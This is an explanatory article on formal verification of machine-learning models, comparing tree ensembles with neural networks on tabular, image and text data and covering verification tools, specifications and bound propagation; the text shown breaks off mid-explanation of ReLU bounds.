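# Does the case for verifiable models carry over from tabular data to perception, language and frontier AI?

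## What is the argument for preferring verifiable models on tabular data?

Tabular data is arranged in rows and columns. Each row is a case, such as a loan applicant or a hospital patient, and each column holds one measured quantity, or feature, such as income or blood pressure. Lenders, hospitals and courts use machine-learning models to predict from this data who will repay, recover or reoffend.

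A common model for this work is the decision tree, a flowchart of threshold tests. A row enters at the top, each test ("is income at most 50,000?") sends it left or right, and the leaf where it ends up holds the prediction. Single trees tend to fit their training data too closely, so practitioners mostly use tree ensembles, which add up the outputs of many trees or take a vote among them. In a random forest, each tree learns from a random part of the data. In a gradient-boosted ensemble, each new tree corrects errors left by the earlier trees. A neural network instead passes the numbers in a row through layers of weighted sums, with a simple non-linear function after each layer. It stores what it has learned in thousands or billions of weights that have no individual meaning.

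Formal verification means proving that a model or program meets a stated requirement for every input in a given set, not only for tested inputs. A model that passes tests on a million past applicants may still fail the requirement on the next one. A proof rules this out if the next applicant falls inside the set. The requirement, written in mathematical form, is called the specification, and the software that looks for a proof is called the verifier. A verifier is sound if it never approves a false property, and complete if it always reaches an answer given enough time. Many useful verifiers are sound but incomplete, and sometimes return "unknown". The most studied specification is local robustness, which requires a model's answer to stay the same for all inputs within a small distance of a given input. If it holds, a rounding error or a deliberate falsehood on a form can't change the decision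 as long as the altered input stays within that distance.

### The argument

Most research on verifying learned models has focused on neural networks. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani (2019), in *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles*, suggested that other models, including trees and tree ensembles, may be more appropriate when verifiability is important. Törnblom works at Saab, the aerospace company, and the intended uses were hazardous. They reasoned that trees have a structure simple enough to analyse systematically, although large ones may still have too many combinations to analyse. The full argument has three premises.

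1. Equal performance: the verifiable model does the task about as well as the best alternative.
2. Affordable verification: an engineer can find proofs about the model with realistic time and computing power.
3. Stateable requirement: what people want from the model fits into a specification over its inputs and outputs.

The conclusion is that whoever deploys the model should choose the verifiable one. A model counts as verifiable here if someone can, with acceptable effort, prove or refute that it meets given requirements.

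The argument is strong largely because it compares models that perform about equally well. Under that premise, choosing a verifiable model gives up almost no accuracy, so nobody has to decide how much accuracy a proof is worth. If the premise fails, a lender or a hospital has to choose between a more accurate model and one with a provable property. If the requirement cannot be stated, a proof may be easy to obtain and correct but still establish something nobody cares about.

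### A proof by hand

Suppose a lender adds the outputs of two trees and approves anyone whose total is above zero. Income and debt are in thousands. Tree A gives +3 if income is above 50. Otherwise it gives −1 if debt is at most 25, and −4 if debt is higher. Tree B gives +2 if income is at most 60. Otherwise it gives +1 if debt is at most 15, and −2 if debt is higher. The lender wants to prove that the system approves every applicant with an income between 40 and 80 and a debt between 0 and 20.

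There are infinitely many such applicants, but the score takes only a handful of values, because each leaf covers a rectangular box of inputs and gives them all the same output. A quick way to bound the score is to add the lowest values that such an applicant can reach in each tree. In tree A that is −1, because the −4 leaf requires a debt above 25. In tree B it is −2. The sum is −3, which is below zero, so the check is inconclusive. No such applicant can score below −3, but the bound is too pessimistic because no one can reach both leaves. The −1 leaf requires an income of 50 or less, and the −2 leaf requires an income above 60.

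A finer attempt goes through the pairs of leaves and throws out those whose boxes do not overlap.

| Leaf of tree A | Leaf of tree B | Applicants in the box who reach both | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | +2 | income 40 to 50 | +1 |
| −1 | +1 | none | |
| −1 | −2 | none | |
| +3 | +2 | income above 50, up to 60 | +5 |
| +3 | +1 | income above 60, debt up to 15 | +4 |
| +3 | −2 | income above 60, debt above 15 | +1 |

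The lowest score is +1, so the requirement holds for everyone in the box. If the lender extends the box to debts of 30, the same procedure finds a counterexample, since an applicant with an income of 45 and a debt of 28 scores −4 + 2 = −2. A second requirement, that a higher income never lowers the score, fails even inside the original box. At a debt of 18, a rise in income from 55 to 65 lowers the score from +5 to +1.

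VoTE, the tool that Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani built, first checks the range of a model's outputs with a bound that takes little compute. It goes through the feasible combinations of leaves only if that fails.

### How hard the problem gets

In *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019) find the exact size of the smallest input change that flips a single tree's decision, in time proportional to the number of nodes. They compute the box of inputs that lead to each leaf, measure the distance from the given input to every box with a different answer, and take the smallest distance.

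Tree ensembles are harder to verify than single trees. An ensemble of 25 trees, each 20 levels deep, has up to 2^500 combinations of leaves. Kantchelian and colleagues proved in 2016 that verifying the robustness of tree ensembles is NP-complete. This means roughly that a proposed counterexample is easy to check, but unless P = NP, no algorithm can find or exclude one for every ensemble in polynomial time (time bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size).

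*Sensitivity Verification for Additive Decision Tree Ensembles* (Ahmad, Tayal and colleagues, 2025) proves that it is NP-hard to tell whether changing a single feature can ever flip an ensemble's decision, although polynomial time is enough for a single tree. The proof starts from a standard NP-hard problem, which is to decide whether some assignment of true and false satisfies every clause in a list, where a clause looks like "v1 or not v2 or v3". Each clause becomes a tree of depth three that outputs one divided by the number of clauses if the assignment satisfies the clause, and −1 if it does not. The trees' total is positive exactly when every clause holds, so a fast way to decide whether the total can be positive would also solve the original problem quickly. Adding one more clause to the construction gives the result about changing a single feature.

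The geometry of boxes makes verification somewhat easier. If every two boxes in a collection overlap, they all share a common region, so a verifier can build up combinations pair by pair. Chen and colleagues use this to bound the verification time for an ensemble of *K* trees, with at most *n* leaves each and *d* features, by the smaller of O(*n*^*K*) and O((2*Kn*)^*d*). This bound is polynomial when the number of features is fixed, but it can still be very large. For 100 trees of 32 leaves and six features, the second expression is about 7 × 10^22. Tools that finish in seconds can do so because they discard combinations early.

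Another option is to train a model that is easier to verify. *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues, 2023) defines a "large-spread" ensemble as one in which any two trees that test the same feature use thresholds more than 2*k* apart, where *k* is the maximum change in the input. In an ordinary ensemble, two trees might test the same feature at thresholds 10 and 12. If the input value is 11 and *k* = 2, lowering the value can flip one tree's prediction and raising it can flip the other's, but no single change can flip both, so knowing that each tree is vulnerable reveals little about whether the vote is. In a large-spread ensemble, a change within *k* can cross a feature's thresholds in at most one tree, so changes that flip different trees involve different features and can be combined freely. For a majority vote, the verifier finds the smallest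 change that flips each tree, combines the smallest of these until they flip a majority, and compares the size of the result with *k*. This takes O(*N* + *m* log *m*) time for *m* trees with *N* nodes in total.

The restriction is severe. Calzavara and colleagues found that any two trees in ordinary random forests trained on their datasets violated it, so their training procedure has to shift thresholds as well as select trees. The guarantee also covers only robustness up to the chosen *k*. A follow-up paper, *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles*, by Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues, extends the idea to boosted trees. Verification takes linear time if the limit *k* applies to each feature separately, but remains NP-hard for the other usual ways of measuring distance. The loss in accuracy was small, between 0 and 0.03 on three datasets. On one of them, a spam-detection set, an existing verifier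 with ten seconds per input could only place the robustness of an ordinary boosted ensemble between 0.61 and 0.97. For the large-spread version, the new tool gave an exact figure of 0.96.

Verifying neural networks falls in the same complexity class as verifying tree ensembles. The usual test case is the ReLU network, whose non-linear function leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. *Reluplex* (2017), which introduced an early verifier for such networks, reports that checking even simple properties of them is NP-complete, and *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) repaired a gap in the proof. The repair shows that the hard part is guessing, for every unit, whether it passes its input through or outputs zero, just as the hard part for an ensemble is choosing one leaf per tree. Once those guesses are made, the remaining problem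 is a linear program, which computers can solve in polynomial time.

The advantage of trees therefore lies in their structure and in practice, not in their worst-case complexity class. A single tree is easy to verify. For a chosen set of leaves, checking whether a single input can reach all of them only requires comparing interval endpoints, while the comparable check on a network requires solving a linear program. Restricted families such as large-spread ensembles are also easy to verify and give up little accuracy.

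### What the tools manage

The 2019 version of VoTE was practical for low-dimensional data with up to 25 trees of depth up to 20, but verification time rose sharply near that limit. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani checked local robustness for 3,000 test cases on a simulated task of predicting vehicle collisions from six inputs. Verification took 367 seconds for a forest of 20 trees at depth 20, and 2,520 seconds for 25 trees of the same depth. The larger forest classified 94.5% of the cases correctly, but the tool could confirm that the answer was correct and stable under input changes of 5% for only 29.6% of them.

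*Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (Devos, Meert and Davis, 2021) presents Veritas, a tool that can give useful results without completing an exact search. Veritas searches for the largest output the ensemble can produce under given constraints on the input. It chooses leaves one tree at a time. At each step, it adds the values of the leaves chosen so far to the largest leaf value still reachable in each remaining tree. The sum is an upper limit on any output those choices could lead to. The upper limit for the whole ensemble tightens as the search continues, and the user can stop at any time. If that limit is below the decision threshold, the proof is complete even if the exact maximum is unknown. Veritas also generates inputs whose outputs are close to the maximum, so it can usually provide an example when a requirement is violated.

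Soundness depends on giving the solver the right problem. Tools for tree ensembles used to handle problems with more than two classes by comparing the classes in pairs. Devos, Cascioli and Davis (2024), in *Robustness Verification of Multi-Class Tree Ensembles*, proved that this can give wrong answers. One input may favour class 0 over class 1, and a different input may favour class 0 over class 2, even though no input favours class 0 over both. On benchmark data, the pairwise method returned incorrect results between 7% and 30% of the time.

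The most direct comparison with neural networks comes from aviation. The prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system, used 45 small neural networks to compress a very large table of manoeuvre advice, and *Reluplex* set out ten requirements for the system. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani (2021) replicated the exercise with trees in *Scaling up Memory-Efficient Formal Verification Tools for Tree Ensembles*. The original training data was not public, so they sampled two million inputs for each network, recorded its advice, and redrew every sample that broke a requirement. They trained boosted ensembles of 200 trees at depth 10 on half of this cleaned data, and the ensembles matched the advice in the other half more than 95% of the time.

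Each requirement applies to between one and 45 of the ensembles, which makes 175 checks. Of these, 168 passed and seven failed. Most took about a second, but one requirement needed half a minute and another ten minutes. The seven failures occurred even though accuracy was high and no row in the training data violated a requirement. The violations were in regions between the samples, so inspecting the data would not have revealed them.

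These results depend heavily on the data having few inputs. On images of handwritten digits, which have 784 inputs, the same tool hit its 60-second limit on 84 images for a forest of 75 trees only five levels deep.

### What a specification over a table can say

The argument assumes that people can state what a model must do. On tabular data they can, largely because columns have names and units. For example, "income between 40 and 80" describes a group of people that a credit officer would recognise. Devos and colleagues express a fairness requirement as a search for two people who differ only in a protected attribute, such as sex or age, and receive different predictions. The ACAS Xu requirements are similar. In one, when the vertical separation is large and the previous advisory was "weak left", the system must either repeat that advisory or report that the aircraft is clear of conflict.

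Even for tabular data, the specification captures less than people want. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani call the ten aviation requirements "mere sanity checks" that do not amount to a safety argument. Fairness has many competing definitions, as Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge, and a model can satisfy the definition above while using postcode as a proxy for ethnicity. A model that gives everyone the same answer satisfies local robustness, which is why Calzavara and colleagues also require the answer to be correct. No useful classifier can be robust everywhere, because two nearly identical applicants on either side of a decision boundary must get different answers. The premise therefore holds for tables in a limited form, since people can state some requirements worth having and can tell what those requirements leave out.

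### Verifiable is not the same as interpretable

The argument for interpretable models is related but different. An interpretable model is built so that a person can follow how an output arises from meaningful quantities. Rudin (2018) made the best-known case for using such models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. Rudin groups boosted trees and random forests with deep neural networks as complex models, and contrasts them with short rule lists, sparse scoring systems and logistic regression. The paper is therefore not a defence of tree ensembles, though it could easily be mistaken for one.

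A model can be verifiable even when no one could understand it by reading it. A single tree with ten thousand leaves is too large to understand that way, but it can be verified in linear time. The 200-tree ensembles in the aviation study are also too large to read, yet a solver could check them in about a second for most requirements.

Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, formalise part of this argument by measuring how hard it is to compute an explanation. One kind of explanation is a "sufficient reason", a set of features whose current values guarantee the prediction whatever values the other features take. Checking a proposed sufficient reason takes polynomial time for a single tree, but for an ensemble it is coNP-complete (as hard as proving that a logic puzzle has no solution). The problem stays hard even if every tree in the ensemble has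 a small constant size, but it becomes tractable if the ensemble has only a few trees. It is intractable for an ensemble of just two linear models, even though people usually consider linear models transparent.

This result is about computation, not human understanding, and it separates explaining a model from verifying it less clearly than the title suggests. Checking whether the answer stays the same when some features are fixed and the rest vary is itself a verification problem, so in the worst case ensembles are hard to explain for much the same reason that they are hard to verify. The two differ in practice because a verifier can check millions of leaf combinations and a loan officer can't. An argument for verifiable models therefore doesn't establish an applicant's right to an understandable reason, nor does Rudin's argument for interpretable models provide the proof an engineer may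 need.

### Do trees still predict as well?

Rudin's evidence bears on the equal-performance premise, and her claim is stronger than the premise requires. She writes that on structured data with meaningful features, there is often no significant difference in performance between complex classifiers and much simpler ones once the analyst has prepared the data well. Her main example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to predict re-arrest. COMPAS draws on more than 130 factors, but a list of three rules about age, sex and prior offences was about as accurate on data from Broward County, Florida. Interpretable models also did as well as black boxes in a 2018 credit-scoring contest that asked entrants to build a black box and then explain it.

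Rudin's explanation is that finite, noisy data usually admits a large set of almost equally good models, which Rudin calls the Rashomon set, and that a large set probably contains a simple member. That is a plausible mechanism rather than a theorem about any given table. Re-arrest and default are also outcomes that no model predicts very well, so they are favourable ground for it. (Rudin drew a policy conclusion too: a possible ban on black boxes, for certain high-stakes decisions, wherever an interpretable model performs equally well.)

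The newer challenge comes from tabular foundation models, which are neural networks trained in advance on many tables. To make predictions for a new table, they take its labelled rows as part of the input, with no separate training run. The best-known line is TabPFN. *TabPFN-3* (2026), a report by its developers, states that such models had displaced boosted trees over the previous year as the strongest predictors on standard benchmarks of small to medium size. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) followed within months, and its references include a competing Google model, TabFM, from June 2026.

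*Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026) compares models on medical tables, with more mixed results. Scores run from 0 to 1, and the boosted-tree score is the better result from two standard packages, XGBoost and LightGBM.

| Dataset | Best boosted trees | TabPFN-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.828 | 0.842 |
| Heart | 0.885 | 0.901 |
| Breast cancer | 0.990 | 0.995 |
| SUPPORT2 | 0.981 | 0.979 |
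| MIMIC | 0.819 | 0.792 |
| eICU | 0.792 | 0.759 |

TabPFN-3 leads on diabetes, heart disease and breast cancer, but by less than the reported spread of the scores. The trees lead on the three hospital-record datasets, and their margin on the intensive-care datasets MIMIC and eICU is much larger than the spread.

The equal-performance premise is therefore weaker than it was, even for tabular data, but it still holds in some cases. The strongest model for a small table is now often a large neural network, and none of the leaf-combining methods above applies to it. A proof about its predictions would have to cover a much larger model, whose behaviour also depends on the rows it receives as context. On these figures, a clinic with a small table might lose one or two hundredths of predictive score by choosing a verifiable ensemble, while a hospital with records like those in MIMIC would lose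 nothing.

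## Which premises fail when the input is an image or a sentence?

The premises of equal performance and a stateable requirement both depend on what each column of the data means. In an image, each column is the brightness of one pixel, which means very little by itself. Boosted trees can test brightnesses just as they test incomes, but a carmaker that used them for its cameras, as a hospital might for its records, would lose a great deal of accuracy.

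### Accuracy on raw pixels

*Deep Forest* (Zhou and Feng, 2017) compared tree ensembles with neural networks on two standard image collections, MNIST and CIFAR-10. On MNIST, which consists of handwritten digits, 28 pixels by 28, a random forest of 2,000 trees classified 96.80% of the test images correctly. LeNet-5, an early convolutional network (one that applies the same small filter at every position in the image), reached 99.05%, so the forest made more than three times as many mistakes. CIFAR-10 consists of small colour photographs of ten kinds of object, so random guessing gets about 10% right. The forest got 50.17% right, while the published score of ResNet, a much deeper convolutional network, was 93.57%.

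Trees did relatively well when training images were scarce. With five training photographs of each of 40 people, the forest recognised 91.0% of the remaining photographs and a small convolutional network recognised 86.5%. With nine of each person, both recognised 95.0%. Zhou and Feng note that networks do better on faces when they are trained on far larger collections.

The best CIFAR-10 scores have risen further since then. DINOv2 is a vision network that learned general-purpose features from a large collection of unlabelled images. *Weight-Space Programming Doesn't Need Transformers* (2026) reports that simple models trained on DINOv2's features reach 95.8% with 100 labelled images and 98.0% with all the labels. Eight small architectures trained on raw pixels with all the labels reached between 49% and 71%, so the high accuracy depends on the pretrained network.

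An obvious workaround is to have a network like DINOv2 turn the image into features and then train a tree ensemble on them. The accuracy would probably be fine, but the proof would start from the features, which have no names or units. It would not cover the step from pixels to features, where most of the processing happens and most of the mistakes could arise.

### What a threshold on one pixel loses

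If someone scrambled the pixels of every image in a collection in the same way, a person could no longer recognise anything, and a convolutional network would lose most of its advantage. A random forest would do as well as before, because its training procedure treats the pixels as an unordered list of columns and ignores which ones are neighbours.

Even comparing two neighbouring pixels is awkward for a tree, because each leaf is a rectangular box of inputs. If brightness runs from 0 to 255, a tree needs at least 256 leaves to tell whether the first pixel is brighter than the second. The answer is no when both pixels are at 100 and when both are at 150, but these two cases can't share a leaf, because a box that contains both also contains the case where the first pixel is at 150 and the second at 100, for which the answer is yes. The same is true of any two cases of equal brightness, so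 each of the 256 needs its own leaf. A single unit in a neural network can make the comparison by subtracting one brightness from the other.

An ensemble can get around this by adding up trees that look at each pixel separately. But the addition is its last step, so it can't use "there is an edge here" as an input to a further test for a wheel. Zhou and Feng conjecture that the main difference is that trees always work on the original features, while each layer of a network computes new features from the previous layer.

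They tested the idea with gcForest, a system that gives trees some of what trees lack. It slides a window across the image, uses forests to classify the contents of each window, and passes the resulting class estimates to further levels of forests. The windows raised accuracy on MNIST from 98.02% to 99.26%, slightly above LeNet-5. On CIFAR-10, the best version in their results table reached 69.00%, well above the plain forest but more than 24 points below ResNet.

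Verifying a model with these gains would take a lot of computation. Each level of gcForest contains eight forests of 500 trees, and every level feeds the next. On MNIST, Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani could list all the feasible leaf combinations for four trees of depth 10, but gave up on five trees after 72 hours. Because each image has 784 pixels, two trees seldom test the same one, so few combinations are contradictory and the tool can discard hardly any. To make robustness checks feasible, they limited noise to one 5-by-5-pixel window at a time and to one brightness level. Some digits still changed class, one of them because of an imperceptible change to a single pixel. The premise that verification is computationally feasible is therefore doubtful for trees on images as well.

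### Accuracy on word counts

The usual way to turn text into a table is to give each word a column. The entry, called TF-IDF, records how often the word occurs in the document, scaled down if the word is common across documents. In *A thorough benchmark of automatic text classification*, Cunha, Rocha and Gonçalves (2025) trained twelve classifiers on 22 datasets, including Llama 3.1, an open language model with eight billion parameters, and random forests on TF-IDF. The scores below are macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and gives rare and common classes equal weight. The linear classifier is a support vector machine, which adds up a weight for each word.

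| Dataset | Random forest | Linear classifier | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WOS-5736 (topics of scientific papers) | 91.0 | 91.2 | 91.9 |
| 20NG (topics of newsgroup posts) | 81.6 | 89.8 | 90.4 |
| SST2 (positive or negative film reviews) | 76.9 | 78.9 | 96.5 |
| TREC (types of question) | 66.0 | 68.8 | 96.1 |

Across all 22 datasets, the forest trails Llama 3.1 by about 17 points on average. On the newsgroup posts, the linear classifier nearly closes the gap using the same word counts, so most of the loss there comes from the trees. On the film reviews, it does hardly better than the forest, so the loss comes from the counts themselves. Word counts usually reveal a post's topic, but they discard word order, which a reviewer's verdict often depends on. For example, "good, not bad" and "bad, not good" produce the same row in the table.

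Boosted trees come closer to equal performance on text. In *ACT* (2025), they scored 83.0%, 96.3% and 96.8% on three text datasets, against 90.3%, 99.5% and 98.4% for BERT, a language model from 2018. Some users might accept the lower scores, particularly as Cunha and colleagues found large language models 590 times slower on average than traditional methods. But performance on text is equal only where a few telltale words are enough to determine the answer.

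### A requirement nobody can write down

Take the lender's requirement that a higher income never lowers the score. As a specification:

*For all applicants x and x′ who differ only in income: if x′ has the higher income, then f(x′) ≥ f(x).*

Every term in it refers to a column of the table or to the model's output, so a verifier can work with it directly. The matching requirement for a car's camera might be:

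*For all images x: if x shows a pedestrian, then f(x) = "pedestrian".*

Nobody can express the condition "x shows a pedestrian" in pixel values. The same pixel can belong to a coat in one frame and to a lamp post or the sky in the next, so no range of brightness indicates a pedestrian. If someone did find an exact formula, it would itself be a perfect pedestrian detector, and the carmaker could install it in place of the network. The requirement "flag every threat" has the same problem when the input is a sentence.

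Engineers encounter this problem early when they try to verify vision systems. In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) wanted to prove that a small aircraft would stay on the runway while a network steered it from camera images. To specify the inputs for which this should hold, they would have had to define, in pixels, every image that looks like a runway. They and others have instead proved related properties that they could state.

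### Small balls and small camera movements

The most common substitute is local robustness in a small ball around a test image that a person has labelled. This avoids having to define a pedestrian, because that person has already decided what the image shows.

The balls these proofs cover are very small. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes a benchmark on CIFAR-10 images in which each colour value may change by one level out of 255. If a cloud dims a scene by a tenth, a pixel at 200 falls to 180, twenty times the change the benchmark allows. Katz and colleagues make the same complaint about runways, where changes in lighting and skid marks matter more than pixel noise. The proof also covers only the balls around images that someone has collected and labelled. Another benchmark in the competition is closer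 to what the carmaker wants, although it too covers only small disturbances to a given picture. It uses a cut-down version of the object detector YOLO and requires that at least one of the detector's boxes still identifies the same object after any such disturbance.

A second substitute replaces pixel noise with camera movement. The MetaRoom benchmark in the same competition starts from a dense three-dimensional scan of a room and computes what a camera would record as it shifts or turns slightly. The benchmark takes each pixel's lowest and highest values during the movement, and the verifier must show that the network's label stays the same for every image within those limits. Camera movement is a physical condition, which makes it an improvement on pixel noise. But the movements are on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre or a quarter of a thousandth of a degree, so a robot driving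 across the room leaves the proven set almost immediately.

### A generator in place of the camera

For the taxiing aircraft, Katz and colleagues adopted the most ambitious substitute, a network trained to generate runway images. The aircraft's state is described by two numbers, its distance from the centre line and the angle between its heading and the runway. One network estimates both from an image, and a simple formula turns the estimates into a steering angle. The generator does the reverse, producing an image from the two state variables. Two further inputs vary details such as how much of a painted dash is in view.

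Connecting the generator's output to the steering network's input creates a combined network with four inputs instead of 128 pixels. In effect, the verifier is working with tabular data again, and two of the inputs have names and units. The requirement that the aircraft stay within ten metres of the centre line is easy to state in terms of those two inputs.

The proof divides the possible states into 16,384 cells. For each cell, a verifier bounds the smallest and largest steering angle that the combined network can output, for any state in the cell and any values of the two extra inputs. The equations of motion then give all the cells the aircraft might reach next. A cell is safe if no chain of such steps leads off the runway. The other cells remain undecided, because the method also counts some steps that can't occur. Katz and colleagues proved that the aircraft stays on the runway from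 any starting position across its width, if its heading is not too far off. They also proved that an aircraft starting within ten degrees of the right heading ends up near the centre line within 16 seconds.

What they proved has this form:

*For every state s and every setting z of the extra inputs, the steering is safe on the image generator(s, z).*

What an airport wants is this:

*For every state s and all real conditions c, the steering is safe on the image camera(s, c).*

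The second follows from the first only if the generator can produce every image that the camera can. Nobody can prove that it does, since the camera and the world in front of it have no formula either. Katz and colleagues acknowledge this and instead measured the distance from each of their 10,000 training images to the nearest image the generator can make for the same state. A small distance is reassuring, but the steering network might still respond badly to the difference. They name adding a proof of robustness around every generated image as future work. The combined guarantee would still depend on new camera images being as close to generated ones as the sampled images were.

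The samples were also narrow, coming from a flight simulator and from one 200-metre stretch of one runway. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) lists the simplifications that made the proof feasible. The network received 8-by-16-pixel grey versions of the original 200-by-360-pixel colour images. The first generator was too complicated for the verifier, so a smaller network that imitated it took its place.

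Researchers have since applied the method to cars. In one family of competition benchmarks described by Ladner and colleagues, one network generates an image of a road with a vehicle at a given distance, a second network estimates the distance from the image, and the verifier checks that the two distances roughly agree. If they don't, the error may be in either network.

Emergency braking is harder to verify, because the proof must cover the car's motion until it stops. In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) divided the starting distances and speeds into 10,000 cells. Using an existing generator of greyscale images, they proved 6,536 cells safe and found a failure in each of the other 3,464. The previous best method had left 38% of the cells undecided. But the generated images score only 0.449 against the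 frames they should reproduce, on a scale where 1 means that two images have the same structure, so even a complete proof about them may show rather little about a real car.

Akinwande and colleagues therefore built better generators. Their colour version scores 0.823, and its extra inputs stand for physical conditions such as lighting, so a range of inputs corresponds to a range of conditions a person could name. This generator brings the specification considerably closer to one that people would recognise as their own, and with it they settled just over 80% of the cells. The frames still came from a driving simulator, however, and they state that no formal guarantee connects the generator to the camera. They also replaced the benchmark's perception network with one that is easier to verify, although the original design estimated distances more than twice as accurately in their tests.

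Even with a perfect generator, someone has to choose the range of conditions the proof covers, and the proof no longer applies when the weather moves outside that range. Zou (2026), in *What Today’s “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, points out that learned models of the world usually leave operating assumptions and safety constraints outside the model. If visibility drops below what the proof assumed, the car needs another way to detect it.

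### Could an equally good interpretable model exist anyway?

A defender of interpretable models can answer that the poor results of forests on pixels don't show that every transparent model must perform poorly. Rudin's argument about Rashomon sets supports this. *Can we Agree?* (2023) defines the Rashomon set of a model class *F* with best member *f\** as the set of all models *f* in *F* whose loss satisfies L(*f*) ≤ L(*f\**) + ε, where ε is the extra loss one is willing to tolerate.

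*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) sketches why a large set of about equally good functions should contain a simple one. Suppose the set is large enough to contain a ball of complicated functions, and that simple functions lie close to every complicated one, as step functions lie close to smooth curves. Then at least one simple function must fall inside the ball, and it performs about as well as the rest.

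The reasoning is sound, but the second assumption is harder to satisfy with images. A step function that divides each input into ten intervals needs 100 boxes for two inputs. For the 128 pixels of the taxiing images, dividing each pixel into just dark and bright gives 2^128 boxes, or about 3 × 10^38, which is too many for the function to be simple in practice. The first assumption also has less support here. Rudin's large sets of models come from noisy data, with boosted trees as the standard of accuracy. Photographs of cats and lorries are not noisy in that way, since people label them with little difficulty, and tree ensembles are a low standard of accuracy for them. Many different neural networks classify such photographs equally well, so a large set of accurate models does exist, but it could consist entirely of neural networks.

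ProtoPNet is better evidence because it is a working model. Rudin's group introduced it in 2019, in *This Looks Like That*. Its convolutional layers turn a photograph into a grid of feature vectors, one for each patch. The network also stores prototypes, each the feature vector of a patch from a training image. It measures how closely each prototype matches the best-fitting patch of the new photograph, then scores each class by adding up these matches with fixed weights. The explanation for a classification is a list of these comparisons, for example that a bird's head and wing resemble those in particular training images.

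On photographs of 200 bird species, ProtoPNet's accuracy was at most 3.5 percentage points below that of the same network without prototypes. *Interpretable Machine Learning* describes networks of this kind as equally accurate, which slightly overstates their accuracy. Still, the gap is far smaller than the 43 points between a random forest and ResNet on CIFAR-10. If the explanations are what they appear to be, an interpretable model can nearly match the accuracy of a standard one on at least one hard image task.

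Later work has cast doubt on that condition. Hoffmann and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that the network compares feature vectors, and two patches can have similar vectors while looking nothing alike to a person. They showed that crafted noise, and even JPEG compression artefacts, could lead to matches that made no sense to people. In 2022 Kim and colleagues tested several explanation methods on people, including ProtoPNet. The explanations increased people's trust even when the prediction was wrong, and did not help them enough to tell right predictions from wrong ones. ProtoPNet's output shows which patches the network matched but not why, because the matching depends on convolutional layers that are as opaque as before.

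Finding such models is another problem. Rudin concedes that they "may be hard to find through optimization", and *Can we Agree?* notes that computing a Rashomon set is NP-hard. But *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) argues that because researchers can now find the set, there is often no excuse for continuing to use black boxes. Algorithms can list the good models in small classes, such as sparse decision trees over a modest table, but no one has a comparable procedure for vision models. Researchers designed ProtoPNet's architecture by hand, and anyone who wants an equally good transparent model for a new perception task has to hope that a similar effort will succeed.

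Even complete success at making a model interpretable would not make it verifiable. ProtoPNet, for example, computes its similarities with a full convolutional network. To prove something about it, one would first have to find a requirement on pixels that is worth proving, and then verify that network.

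## How large a neural network can be verified?

If no model that is easier to verify matches a neural network on images, a carmaker can still try to verify the network itself. This would sacrifice no performance if the carmaker could verify the network it would have used anyway, but networks with useful proofs are usually less accurate than the best ones. In 2026 a verifier proved properties of a network as large as an image classifier with 138 million parameters (the weights a network has learned). But the computation a proof needs depends on how many inputs it covers as well as on the size of the network.

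### Intervals, lines and cases

The leading verifiers rely on bound propagation. They start with a range for each input and compute the range of every quantity in the network, layer by layer. If the output's range lies inside what the specification allows, the proof is complete.

The simplest version uses intervals. Suppose a network has two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, each between −1 and 1, and its first layer computes

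*y*₁ = *x*₁ + *x*₂ and *y*₂ = *x*₁ − *x*₂.

Both results lie between −2 and 2. If the next layer computes *z* = *y*₁ + *y*₂, adding the limits gives the range [−4, 4], which is twice as wide as the true range. *y*₁ and *y*₂ can't both reach 2 at once, because the first requires *x*₂ = 1 and the second requires *x*₂ = −1. The lender's quick check had the same flaw, since it added the lowest leaves of two trees even though no applicant could reach both leaves.

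Linear bounds avoid the mistake by keeping a formula for each quantity in terms of the original inputs. Substituting the formulas for *y*₁ and *y*₂ gives *z* = 2*x*₁, because the *x*₂ terms cancel. The verifier then puts in the limits of *x*₁ and gets the exact range, [−2, 2].

The slack in intervals compounds with depth. If the network keeps applying the same two sums, every further pair of layers doubles the true range but quadruples the interval. After ten layers the true range is ±32 and the interval is ±1,024. After twenty layers the true range is ±1,024 and the interval is more than ±1,000,000.

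Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, measured this effect on networks that classify handwritten digits. To divide a network between two graphics processors (GPUs), they replaced some of the linear bounds inside it with intervals. The final bounds moved by less than a ten-millionth for a two-layer network, about 5 for a four-layer network, and almost 800 for a six-layer network. The wider bounds were still sound, but bounds that loose are almost certainly useless for proving that one class scores higher than another.

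Linear formulas alone can't describe a whole network, because each layer also applies a non-linear function, usually ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. If the verifier already knows that *y* is always positive, or always negative, ReLU is a straight line over the relevant range and the formula stays exact. If the range runs from a negative number *l* to a positive number *u*, the verifier encloses ReLU between two lines:

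λ*y* ≤ ReLU(*y*) ≤ *u*(*y* − *l*)/(*u* − *l*), for any slope λ between 0 and 1.

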